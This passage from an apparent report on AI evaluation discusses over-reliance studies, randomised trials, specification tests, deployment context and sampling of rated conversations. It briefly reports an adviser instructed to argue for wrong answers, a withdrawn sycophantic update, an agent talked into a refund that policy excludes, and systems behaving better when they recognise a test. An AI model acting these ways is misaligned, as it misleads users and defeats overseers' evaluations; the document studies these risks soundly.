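Even a rise in correct decisions does not necessarily mean better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time and asked them to judge whether used cars were overpriced. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each verdict. The added verdicts and explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent.

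The gain came from people following the AI more. With the fuller display, they followed correct advice 77.4 per cent of the time, up from 67.8 per cent without it, but they overruled wrong advice only 35.4 per cent of the time, down from 43.8 per cent. The fall in overruling could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that people became better at spotting errors. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the car would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than either group.

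Users may not learn from experience which assistants to trust unless they find out whether the answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested AI advisers that were consistently right or consistently wrong over a series of conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate adviser persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the two advisers were about equally persuasive, at 38 per cent for the accurate one and 48 per cent for the inaccurate one.

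Even with feedback, people were not good at explaining the errors. In the first experiment, participants with the inaccurate adviser thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. Users who notice that a system is unreliable may still be unable to say whether it is incompetent or working against them.

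The results of a reliance test depend on which errors the researchers plant. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues found that six caught a broken requirement but only one caught a factual error, so the main study used only broken requirements. People would probably have accepted even more faulty answers if the faults had been factual. Participants knew they were supposed to evaluate the answers, and they saw far more errors than most users would. Researchers also need to know the right answer in advance, so they can't test many of the personal questions people ask chatbots.

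### Randomised trials with independent outcomes

A randomised trial can measure a system's effects without requiring a known right answer to every question. METR's trial compared recorded hours on randomly assigned tasks, and so detected a slowdown that the programmers had missed. The same design can measure effects that no user would think to mention in a rating.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Depending on the condition, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, knew the person's answers to a long survey, or had no personal information. Besides opinions of the chatbot, the researchers measured how willing people were to seek advice from other people. In another task, the AI suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended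 on submitting plausible ideas, so accepting an impossible one was a sign of over-reliance.

Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. Talking to the chatbot could also affect how willing people said they were to ask others for advice. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of thinking about relationships for five days.

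Trials take time, and a developer may have replaced the model before the results are ready. Trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 992 users would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one such person. Finding such harms requires either records from a very large number of conversations or tests that deliberately create the dangerous situation.

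### Tests against a published specification

A developer or an outsider can create such situations and check whether the system does what a published document requires. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, discourages sycophancy, and the company promised to test for it after withdrawing its April update. A company's refund policy can serve the same purpose. If a customer persuades a shop's AI agent to refund a purchase that the policy excludes, the customer will be delighted, but the agent will fail a test against the policy.

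Tests that check a system against its specification can detect misconduct even when users approve of it or cannot see it, and a developer can repeat them before every release. However, they cover only what the specification mentions and the testers think to try. A system can also pass by following a bad rule, so somebody has to judge the specification itself. A system that recognises a test may behave better during it than with real users.

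### The model and the product built on it

Many tests examine a model on its own, whereas people use it inside a product. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the difference as

B = f(M, S, C)

A deployed system's behaviour can depend on more than the model. It can also depend on what the developer builds around the model, such as instructions, memory, tools and the user interface, and on the context, including who uses and who supervises the system. Testing the model alone cannot establish how the deployed system will behave unless these other factors stay fixed or make no difference.

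For example, two hospitals might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first reply. The other has the model collect the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The model's benchmark scores are the same in both hospitals, but a patient who hasn't yet mentioned an allergy is safer in the second.

Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, and found that none scored whether a system helps users check its answers. They then tested three models on this in four set-ups, one of which included an instruction to support checking. On a scale from 0 to 2, that instruction raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A safeguard that works with one model may therefore do nothing when a company switches to another.

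Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product achieves the company's goals, but not whether users can verify its output or who has to correct its mistakes. They are answering the objection that companies don't need to infer anything from benchmarks because they already study their products in use, through usage data and A/B tests. They accept that companies' own evaluations are worth standardising. They propose that anyone who claims a system is aligned should report separate evidence about the model, its interactions with users and the effect of different set-ups, and state which deployments the claim covers.

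The argument shows that evidence is missing, not that deployed systems are misaligned. The experiment scored transcripts, so it shows that Claude offered more help with checking but doesn't show whether users caught more errors. That is worth testing separately, because people in the study of used-car prices did not get better at spotting the AI's mistakes when they received more information about its reasoning.

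### Outside assessors and affected people

A developer chooses its own tests and has an interest in passing them. Outsiders can choose different ones, as University of Michigan researchers did when they checked Epic's sepsis model against patients' records. How much outsiders find depends on their access. METR examined confidential evidence at Anthropic, but readers of its report could not check most of the evidence behind it.

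Assessors can also look for effects on people who never used the system. Sampling records is a better way to find these effects than relying on complaints, because many of those affected don't know that an AI was involved. An employer that sorts job applications with AI could ask experienced recruiters to reassess a random sample of the rejected ones without seeing the AI's verdict. If the recruiters would have interviewed many of those applicants, the employer has found a fault that neither its hiring managers nor the applicants could have reported.

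Asking affected people how satisfied they are would bring back some of the problems with user ratings. A rejected applicant is likely to be unhappy even if the decision was fair, and a successful one may be happy with an unfair process. It is more useful to ask people about things they can observe, such as whether the employer's record of their qualifications was accurate and whether they had a chance to correct any errors. When the interests of users and other people conflict, these measurements show what each side gains or loses, but someone still has to decide what is fair.

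### Uses for acceptance data

Acceptance data cost little to collect, arrive quickly and cover far more situations than any test. They are particularly useful for detecting faults that users can see. If thumbs-down ratings double on the day of an update, something has probably broken, and the developer can find out within hours.

Measures of acceptance can also reveal unmet needs, especially when users explain their responses. In the study of clarifying questions, participants who were not asked any often wrote that they wanted a different option to suit their tastes, which was information only they could supply. Low adoption can also suggest that a system is awkward or solves a problem nobody has. Adoption data also help developers judge whether a safeguard drives users away. Jo and colleagues concede that making users stop and think may frustrate them and reduce adoption, and users who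 switch to a product without the safeguard lose its protection.

Unusually good ratings, like unusually bad ones, can help a developer decide what to investigate. If an update makes people much happier with relationship advice, the developer should read some of those conversations before assuming the advice has improved.

Reviewers also need a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 conversations received a thumbs-down, and that 50 of those contained a serious error, as did 180 of the remaining 9,000. Thumbs-down ratings help reviewers find errors, because serious errors are two and a half times as common in the conversations that received one. But reviewers who read only those conversations will find 50 errors and won't know about the other 180. A random sample of 500 from the rest would contain about ten, which is enough to show that most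 of the serious errors are in conversations that users did not mark down.
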